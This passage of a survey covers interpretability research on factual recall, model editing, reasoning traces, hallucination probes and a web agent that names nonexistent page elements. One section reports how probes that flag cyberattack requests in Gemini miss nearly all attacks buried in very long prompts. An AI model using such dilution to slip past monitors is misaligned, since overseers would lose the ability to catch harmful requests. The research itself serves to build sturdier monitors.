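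The order from bridge entity to answer also breaks down in longer chains. Liu and colleagues found this order in two-hop questions. But in four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. This resembles the enrichment and extraction steps that Geva and colleagues described for single facts. Alternatively, the model may sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question, a shortcut that Liu and colleagues' framework allows for.

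Agents also need to combine facts they have just read, which can be just as hard. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The test consisted of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a birth year. No model reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest training runs produced the first signs of the ability, but most of the advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

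### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The clearest example of two-hop reasoning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released to the public in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph of the features behind that answer.

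In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together with the Texas features, these make "Austin" the most likely next word. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The model appears to use two-step reasoning and a direct association at the same time.

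The graph describes a replacement model, which imitates Claude using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the explanation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

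The most convincing test replaced the bridge entity. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the specific wrong answer that the explanation predicted. This is stronger evidence than back-patching, which shows only that some change to the internal states leads to the right answer.

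The example shows that a production model can do latent two-hop reasoning, but not how often it does. The researchers gained satisfying insight from attribution graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes.

### What happens to other facts after an edit

Editing a fact is another way to test whether a model combines what it knows. If researchers edit a model's knowledge so that the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?". In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with questions that require a chain of two to four facts (hops). They used only chains in which GPT-J knew every fact, edited between one and four of those facts, and gave credit if the model answered any of three phrasings correctly. The table shows results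 for GPT-J and for Vicuna-7B, a model based on LLaMA. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once.

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-J with ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| GPT-J with MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, unedited | – | 30.2% | 36.1% |
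| Vicuna-7B with ROME | 99.7% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Vicuna-7B with MEMIT | 95.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

The edited models could nearly always repeat the new fact, but they could rarely use it.

This is unsurprising, because ROME ties the new fact to the subject's name in one MLP layer. Suppose researchers edit the name of Stevie Wonder's mother. The prompt about "Superstition" doesn't contain his name, and the model may identify him only after the edited layer, in which case the edit has no effect. If researchers instead edit the singer of "Superstition", ROME chooses a value that makes the model output the new singer's name, but later layers may not be able to use that value to look up the singer's mother. Written reasoning should help with both problems, because the model writes the bridge entity's name before it needs the next fact. It raised GPT-J's score with ROME from 7.4% to 19.9%, which was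 still only half the unedited model's score.

Zhong and colleagues got much better results by storing the new facts in an external memory and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against the memory.

Even the high scores for recalling the edited fact itself depend on how researchers measure recall. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct a model's wrong answers to questions. Success rates were about 96% in earlier tests, but the average across six editing methods was 38.5% when Llama 2 7B had to write its own answer. Two methods did especially badly and lowered this average, but even ROME achieved only 58.5%, compared with 95.5% under the old scoring.

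Two features of the old tests account for most of the difference. The tests fed the model the correct earlier tokens as it answered, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. This hid a common failure, in which the model gave the right answer and then added something false. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. So a result for short answers may not hold for slightly longer ones, even when the question is the same and needs only one fact.

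Edits can also damage unrelated facts. To find out why, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small two-layer model on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings. Each fact specified which entity was one to four places away from another in a given ring. The model learned these facts well and could combine two of them correctly in 79–94% of new cases, depending on the ring. When the researchers plotted its internal states, the entities also formed rings.

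They then used ROME to correct single facts that the model had got wrong. On average, one correction lowered recall of other facts by about 22 percentage points and accuracy on combined facts by about 30. The damage was just as large in the rings that the edit hadn't touched. When the researchers instead inserted false facts, the damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one. Moving the answer one place around the ring lowered recall by about 2 points, while moving it two places lowered recall by about 67. The more an edit distorted the rings in the model's internal states, the more accuracy fell (r² = 0.905).

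Nishi and colleagues conclude that related facts share a common structure inside the model and that an edit distorts this structure to fit in the new fact. They found a similar pattern when they edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, where larger changes distorted the ring of months more and lowered scores on a general reasoning test. But they made 36 edits for each size of change. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, single edits to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had only minor side effects. Distortion may therefore damage larger models too, but the large losses from a single edit probably reflect how small and tightly organized the artificial world was.

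### Recall in models that reason in writing

A model can avoid running out of layers by writing the bridge entity down. Once it has written "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", the name goes through the network from the first layer, and finding his mother becomes ordinary single-fact recall. Like back-patching, writing in effect sends a result from the upper layers back to the bottom, but Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning, or chain of thought, to work far better. Limits on latent reasoning therefore matter less for agents that reason in writing, at least when they write down the fact they need.

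Written reasoning also helps with questions that need only one fact, though this benefit is harder to explain. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. When they sampled up to 100 answers per question, reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. They found no evidence that complex questions benefited more than simple ones.

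They found two reasons for the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no information, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Adding more repetitions eventually stopped helping, and filler never matched real reasoning. Unlike a written bridge entity, filler can't carry a result back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. But it gives the model more token positions at which to process the question.

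The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned reasoning off again and gave the model the facts from that list, except any that gave the answer away. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

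*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored, rather than derive new ones. Models don't always use reasoning for recall as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to think step by step improved its recall by just over one percentage point but didn't help with mathematics.

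The standard account of recall covers only a single pass through the network. It may still describe each lookup, but it doesn't explain why a model that fails to recall a fact immediately can recall it after writing about something related.

Relying on recalled facts also has a drawback, because the model may recall them wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. This is still a correlation. To show that a particular sentence caused a wrong answer, researchers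 have to change the sentence and see whether the answer changes.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

Activation patching at a single token position is badly suited to explaining how a model reached an answer through written reasoning. A written solution may be thousands of tokens long, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. If a researcher patches the position just before the final answer, the result may show only that the model copied the answer from the previous line. The decision that led to the answer may be hundreds of tokens earlier, where a patch would change all the text that follows. A model can also write out correct reasoning and then give a memorized answer that contradicts it, in which case the written steps don't explain the answer.

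Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore treat the sentence as the basic unit and measure its effect by resampling. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To measure the effect of a sentence S, the researchers:

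1. keep everything up to and including S, let the model finish the solution 100 times, and record the final answers A;
2. remove S and everything after it, let the model continue 100 times from that point, and record the final answers A′;
3. keep only those continuations from step 2 in which the new sentence T differs clearly in meaning from S, since otherwise the model has simply written S again;
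4. compare the two sets of answers.

In their notation, the importance of S is D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The condition T ≉ S stands for step 3.

One of the problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first arrived at 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model became steadily less likely to reach the right answer. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and that likelihood rose sharply. It later reached 19, identified the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic and found its mistake.

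An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, would have missed the importance of sentence 13. At that point the model had chosen a better approach but hadn't yet done the calculation, so its answer would still have been wrong. Across all the solutions, the older method gives most weight to sentences that carry out calculations. Resampling gives more weight to sentences in which the model plans or reconsiders its work. Sentences that recall facts made up a fifth of the text but mattered less than either.

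That last result suggests that even a complete account of factual recall would leave out many of the steps that determine the outcome of a long solution. It doesn't contradict the findings on false facts, because mathematics problems depend much less on obscure knowledge than questions about Nepalese kings do.

Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, most often sentences used for planning, reconsidering or checking. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. This test extends the attention knockout that Geva and colleagues used on single facts. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, so the two methods will often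 pick out different sentences.

Resampling needs no access to the model's internal states, and it measures a sentence's effect on everything the model writes afterward. But it doesn't reveal which components of the network produced the sentence or responded to it. It can also underestimate a sentence's effect when the model would have reached the same idea later anyway. It also takes a lot of computation, since generating 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences means 14,400 partial solutions to explain one solution. Resampling an agent would take even more resources, because every continuation that edits a file or submits a form needs its own copy of the environment.

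## Error detectors trained on one-line answers and tried on long answers

Error detectors offer a way to test whether short-answer research remains useful in practice for long answers. The test is to train a probe on one-line answers, run it on answers several paragraphs long, and compare its AUC with that of a probe trained on long answers. These probes are mostly meant to detect hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported.

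### Features for known and unknown names

Most research on factual recall used facts that the model got right. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked at what happens when a model knows nothing about the subject. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active at the last token of one kind of name but not the other. For each feature they calculated:

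s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Steering with these features changed the models' behavior. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. Adding the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the heads that normally extract the answer from it, even when the model knew the name. These effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

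So the account of recall extends to one kind of failure, in which the model answers even though it has nothing to recall. But these features respond to names, and a model that recognizes Michael Jordan can still get his birth year wrong. To predict wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature, measured just before the model answers, which had an AUC of 0.73 in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

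### Transfer between kinds of question

Probes detect errors better at the exact answer than at the end of a long response. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions in their own words, then trained probes at different token positions. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal was strongest at "Hartford". For one Mistral model, the probe's AUC rose from 0.71 at the last token of the response to 0.85 at the end of the exact answer on trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics problems.

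Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than guessing, but they rarely beat a method that needs no training and just takes the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer. The probes beat that method mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models represent truthfulness in several ways, depending on the skill involved.

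In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found an even larger drop. They trained detectors on individual MLP neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from six domains, including trivia, law, finance and code. The average AUC was 0.783 on the domain a detector was trained on and 0.563 on a different one. When they retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 47% on average. Many sets of neurons can evidently be used to detect the same hallucinations, so different sets don't imply different mechanisms. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. The poor transfer is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a detector outside its training domain.

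These experiments changed the kind of question. Moving from trivia to long answers usually changes both the subject matter and the length of the answer, so a detector could fail because of either change.

### Labeling a long answer entity by entity

A trivia answer is right or wrong as a whole, whereas a biography may contain 30 correct details and five invented ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, therefore labeled each entity separately. An entity here is a name, date, quantity, citation or similar detail. Their procedure had three steps:

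1. A model answers prompts that ask for as many specifics as possible. The prompts come from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from a new set about ten times as large, which adds biographies, court cases and requests for citations.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet marks the entities in each answer, searches the web for evidence and labels each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as hallucinated.
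3. Each token inside an entity gets that entity's label, so the labels line up with the model's internal states.

The probe gives every token i a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

p_i = σ(w·h_i + b)

Here h_i is the residual stream at that token, about 95% of the way through the layers. The probe learns w and b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

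Training on every token equally would be a mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but all the tokens have the label "hallucinated". The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label y. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight c_i of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers entities s and depends only on the highest-scoring token in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity. At test time, each entity also gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

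A second version of the probe also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. These improve detection but, unlike a linear probe, can change what the model writes.

The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. For a long answer, the researchers stopped the answer just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped those with the same meaning. If p(c) is the share of continuations in group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c). The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

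| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were most useful on long answers, where none of the uncertainty measures had an AUC above 0.76 for either of the two main models. On trivia, a simpler measure sometimes did as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

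Even the best long-answer results fall short of what a deployed system would need. On LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score was too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

### From trivia to long answers, and back

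The probes in the table were trained on long answers and some trivia, so their results don't show whether training on short answers is enough. To find out, Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on only one kind of answer.

On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below those trained on trivia. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below the long-trained ones. Training on more trivia improved them, but the gap remained at every training set size. In the main experiment, the linear probe for this model scored 0.85 on LongFact. If the long-trained probes scored about the same in this comparison, the trivia-trained ones scored around 0.75, no better than perplexity (0.76), which measures how low a probability the model gave its own words and needs no training. That would match what Orgad and colleagues found when they tested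 probes on tasks the probes weren't trained on.

Length may not be the only cause of the gap. The researchers kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, so the trivia-trained probes had no borderline cases to learn from. A trivia answer also has only one labeled entity, while a long answer has many. The experiment shows that training on this kind of trivia transfers poorly to long answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of difficulty, subject matter or the number of labels.

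Changing the model mattered less than changing the answer length. Probes with adapters, trained on long answers from one model, lost only 0.02–0.04 AUC when tested on text from another. The test ran the second model's text through the first model, on which the probes had been trained.

The result on mathematics is more surprising because the probes were trained on names and dates, which rarely appear in solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and checked whether this predicted a wrong final answer. Length may explain part of the probes' success, because the highest score in a text tends to rise with length and hard problems tend to need long solutions. But perplexity and token entropy had the same advantage, and for Llama 3.3 70B they scored 0.78 and 0.69, compared with 0.86 for the linear probe. The probes had apparently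 learned something about errors in general, although for the smaller model semantic entropy did as well as the linear probe.

### How good are the labels?

All the figures for long answers depend on Claude's labels, which Obeso and colleagues checked. A person who independently labeled 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure caught 729 of these (80.6%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed. They suspect the procedure does worse on real answers, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to check.

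The labels could also exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of training. Probes trained on long answers learn from labels produced by the same procedure that later grades them, including its mistakes, while probes trained on trivia don't. This can't explain the whole gap, because the probes trained on long answers also did well on trivia, where the researchers judged each answer against a known correct one.

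Labeling single entities misses some errors. A false statement that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 may contain a real person, a real academy and a real year. The labeling procedure sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but it wasn't designed to find false relationships between real things.

### When the context grows

A long answer is still only one turn of a conversation. An agent's context keeps growing, and a probe's scores may change meaning as it does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe on yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question q, they compared the probe's score φ for the true answer a⁺ and the false answer a⁻:

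margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means the probe ranks true answers above false ones. When the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin turned negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples.

The retrained probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin hardly changed for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model had also started to get these questions wrong. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to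 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It changed much less after science-fiction stories. The conversations had little effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, more on the 12-billion-parameter model and the most on the largest. The researchers tested few conversations and mostly replayed scripts that the model hadn't written, though a conversation it took part in gave similar results. An agent reading web pages isn't playing a role in this sense, so its internal states may be more stable. But the results show that a probe can keep working on general facts while it fails on the subject being discussed.

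Longer inputs can also make a probe fail in a much simpler way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then placed attack requests before, after or among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each probe missed.

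| How the probe combines token scores | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Average weighted by learned attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The plain average fails because a request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only about one part in 9,000 to the result. Using the highest-scoring short window avoids this dilution without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Using the highest-scoring single tokens can cause false alarms, since a long prompt offers more chances for one. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the window method.

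A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on true and false statements for two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes always read the last token. They worked on short conversations that ended with a falsehood but did very poorly when small talk followed the falsehood. Ending every conversation with a request to check it for lies greatly improved the results. Even an unrelated request to count letters helped somewhat, so part of the problem was that the conversations ended in different ways.

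*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that probes reading the model's state before it answers work best when answers are short and constrained. On long, multi-step tasks, they do worse than detectors that have access to the answer, because some of the uncertainty doesn't resolve until the model writes its answer.

### Training data, pooling or representation

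Pooling, the way a probe combines scores from many tokens, explains most of the failures on long Gemini prompts but not why trivia-trained probes did worse on long answers, because Obeso and colleagues scored one entity at a time and used the same rule for both kinds of probe.

A lack of information in the model's internal states can't explain that gap either, because a linear probe trained on long answers could read the error signal from them. The trivia-trained probe had learned the wrong direction for it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, help explain how this can happen. They compared the model's average internal states for true and false answers, using answers supplied by three datasets rather than generated by the model. Removing the direction between the two averages reduced detection to guessing (0.499), so the signal within a dataset depended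 heavily on that one direction. But the directions for different datasets were close to perpendicular, so a probe that relies on one of them would pick up little of the signal in another dataset.

Broader training data can fix poor transfer between datasets, at least for some kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or ethics, worked on the others, but they almost completely failed (AUC around 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including these changed answers. Poor transfer between two datasets is therefore not enough to support Orgad and colleagues' inference that a model has no general representation of truth.

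Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes with weights w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Σ is the covariance of the internal states in the test data, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation explains less than it seems to, because if probe B is nearly perfect on that data, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will almost inevitably do well too.

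Training data is therefore the most likely cause of the gap between trivia and long answers, though how much length itself contributes is unclear. The reversals during conversations are harder to classify. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on isolated questions and opposite-day prompts, not on long conversations, so a direction that stays stable throughout a conversation may exist, but finding it would require labeled examples from such conversations. The same probably holds for agents, including the tool calls and coding sessions that later sections cover, and those examples are expensive to label.

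A detector that works in every domain may also be of little use for correcting errors. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along a direction that identified truth in every domain, the model performed slightly worse. But steering it along directions specific to one domain made it more confident in correct answers.

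## A web agent that names page elements that do not exist

A web agent that tries to click a button that isn't on the page makes much the same kind of mistake as a chatbot that invents a date, except that the agent's prompt lists the real buttons. Aghzal and colleagues used this error to test how much standard interpretability tools can explain about a working agent.

### The agent and its error

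The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. It attempted 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, and could take up to ten steps on each. At every step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified text version of the page, a list of available actions and up to three of the agent's earlier steps. The agent had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. The prompt also included an instruction, in capital letters, not to output any action that wasn't on the list.

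Each action includes a selector, a string that picks out one element in the page's code. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the used-car site CarMax, the agent tried to type the car's name into a text box with this selector:

`//input[contains(@placeholder,"Search make, model, or keyword")]`

No such box was on the list, but clicking the "Shop" link would have been valid. The researchers counted actions not on the list as hallucinated, and these made up 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions.

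The most common errors involved elements with names such as "Search", "Explore" and "Find". To see how these errors arose, Aghzal and colleagues converted the residual stream into token probabilities just before the agent wrote the name. In hallucinated actions, layers 21 to 27 favored these generic labels, while in valid actions they favored words from the actual page. The last layers of a model that is about to write "Search" are bound to favor "Search", so this difference is not very revealing. It is more revealing that layer 24 often favored the Chinese word for "search", which suggests that the model had selected the idea of searching before it selected an English label. The researchers conclude that the agent commits to a generic plan that doesn't fit the website.

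A conflict between memory and context could also explain the CarMax error. "Search make, model, or keyword" is likely text for a car dealer's search box, and the model may have memorized it from this site or a similar one. The experiment can't distinguish a memory of particular websites from a general expectation that websites have search boxes. Tests on invented websites could, since the model can't have memorized those.

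Aghzal, Stein and Yao found in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) that the frequency of this error depends heavily on how the agent has to state its choice. They tested GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 104 web tasks. When it had to write out the whole action, 34% of its actions were invalid, about the same share as for Qwen. When it only had to give the number of an action on the list, the share fell to 2%, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure. A third version of the agent could also search Google or open any web address. Only 3% of its actions were invalid, but 32% of the addresses it opened led to pages that didn't exist. Changing the interface therefore changed the type of error more than it reduced the model's uncertainty.

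### Adjusting attention heads and MLP layers

An earlier account of hallucination suggested which components to examine. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama models that answered questions or wrote summaries from a document containing the right information. They weren't studying single-fact recall, but they built on the idea that MLP layers store facts and attention heads copy information from the context. For each MLP layer, they measured how much the layer changed the model's prediction:

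P = JSD(q(x_before) ‖ q(x_after))

Here q converts the residual stream into token probabilities, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The researchers took a high P to mean that the layer had added a lot of information from memory. They also calculated a score, E, for each attention head, based on how similar the model's state at the current token is to its states at the document tokens the head attended to most.

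In hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B, the upper MLP layers had higher P scores, and 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower E scores. Sun and colleagues concluded that models hallucinate when the upper MLP layers add too much from memory and the model ignores or loses what the copying heads retrieve. When they strengthened those heads and weakened those MLP layers, GPT-4o judged the answers somewhat more truthful.

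The same mechanism could plausibly explain the web agent's error, with the action list in place of the document. Aghzal and colleagues began by trying to turn valid actions into hallucinated ones. They multiplied the output of one MLP layer by ten, or added noise to one attention head. Changing most components had little effect. When an action became invalid, it often looked nothing like the agent's natural errors. Amplifying layer 15, for example, produced "VAR-1" followed by a long row of zeros. The researchers infer that no single component is responsible for the natural errors. But a tenfold increase might garble the output whatever the layer normally does.

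They then tried to repair hallucinated actions by adjusting several components at once. Most of the 44 combinations they tried strengthened attention heads and weakened MLP layers, as Sun and colleagues had done. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of MLP layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. For every 1,000 actions, it would fix 29 hallucinated actions and break 16 valid ones, reducing the number hallucinated from 326 to 313. Only 17 of the 44 combinations fixed a larger share of the hallucinated actions than they broke of the valid ones.

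Aghzal and colleagues argue that if a few components were responsible, adjusting them would have worked consistently. They conclude that the computation is distributed across many components, which violates the assumption of localizability. The result is evidence against a simple fix of this kind, but there are several reasons to doubt the broader conclusion.

One is the timing of these adjustments, which the researchers made when the agent was about to write the element's name. By then, the agent in the CarMax example had already chosen to type into a text box and had written half of the selector. Even steering, the study's most successful method, fixed at most 46% of errors at this point, compared with 85% when applied earlier. The component adjustments might also have worked better earlier.

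Restoring a single MLP layer also did almost nothing in studies of factual recall, so by a strict standard factual recall would look distributed too. Locating a fact didn't reliably show where to edit it, so a failed repair is weak evidence about where the error arises.

The earlier account of hallucination may also have been wrong in its original setting. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) examined the detector that Sun and colleagues had built from their two scores. In the main test set, answers that turn structured data into text contain hallucinations far more often than other answers, and a rule that labels all of them hallucinated and all other answers correct had nearly the same AUC as the detector. If the account doesn't explain hallucinations in summaries well, its failure in a web agent is weak evidence about whether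 such findings carry over to agents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that the detector has to store every attention weight, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the memory it needs. This is a practical problem for web agents, because web pages are long.

But some evidence from a related model suggests that behavior typical of agents isn't always distributed. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to call tools through reinforcement learning. The paper traced this ability to a single feature using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the internal states of two models with one shared set of features. However, an ability that a model acquired in one round of training may be easier to localize than an error with several causes.

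### Which part of the prompt matters

Activation patching showed that the list of actions influences the error but did not identify which property of the list is responsible. The researchers took cases in which the agent had invented an element whose name began with "Search". As in causal tracing, they added noise to one part of the prompt and then restored the original internal states one at a time. The table shows the probability of "Search" after the noise was added and the most that restoring a single state recovered.

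| | Noise in the start of the selector | Noise in the task description | Noise in the action list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Search" with noise | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.325 |
| Recovered by restoring the residual stream | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.360 |
| Recovered by restoring attention | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Recovered by restoring an MLP layer | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.067 |

Only noise in the action list made "Search" much less likely. The recovery of 0.360 comes from the last of the 28 layers, apparently at the position where the model is about to write "Search". The state there determines the next token almost directly, so restoring it will bring back the original prediction wherever the model computed it. The smaller figures for attention and MLP layers are more informative, because they show that no single layer of either kind recovered much.

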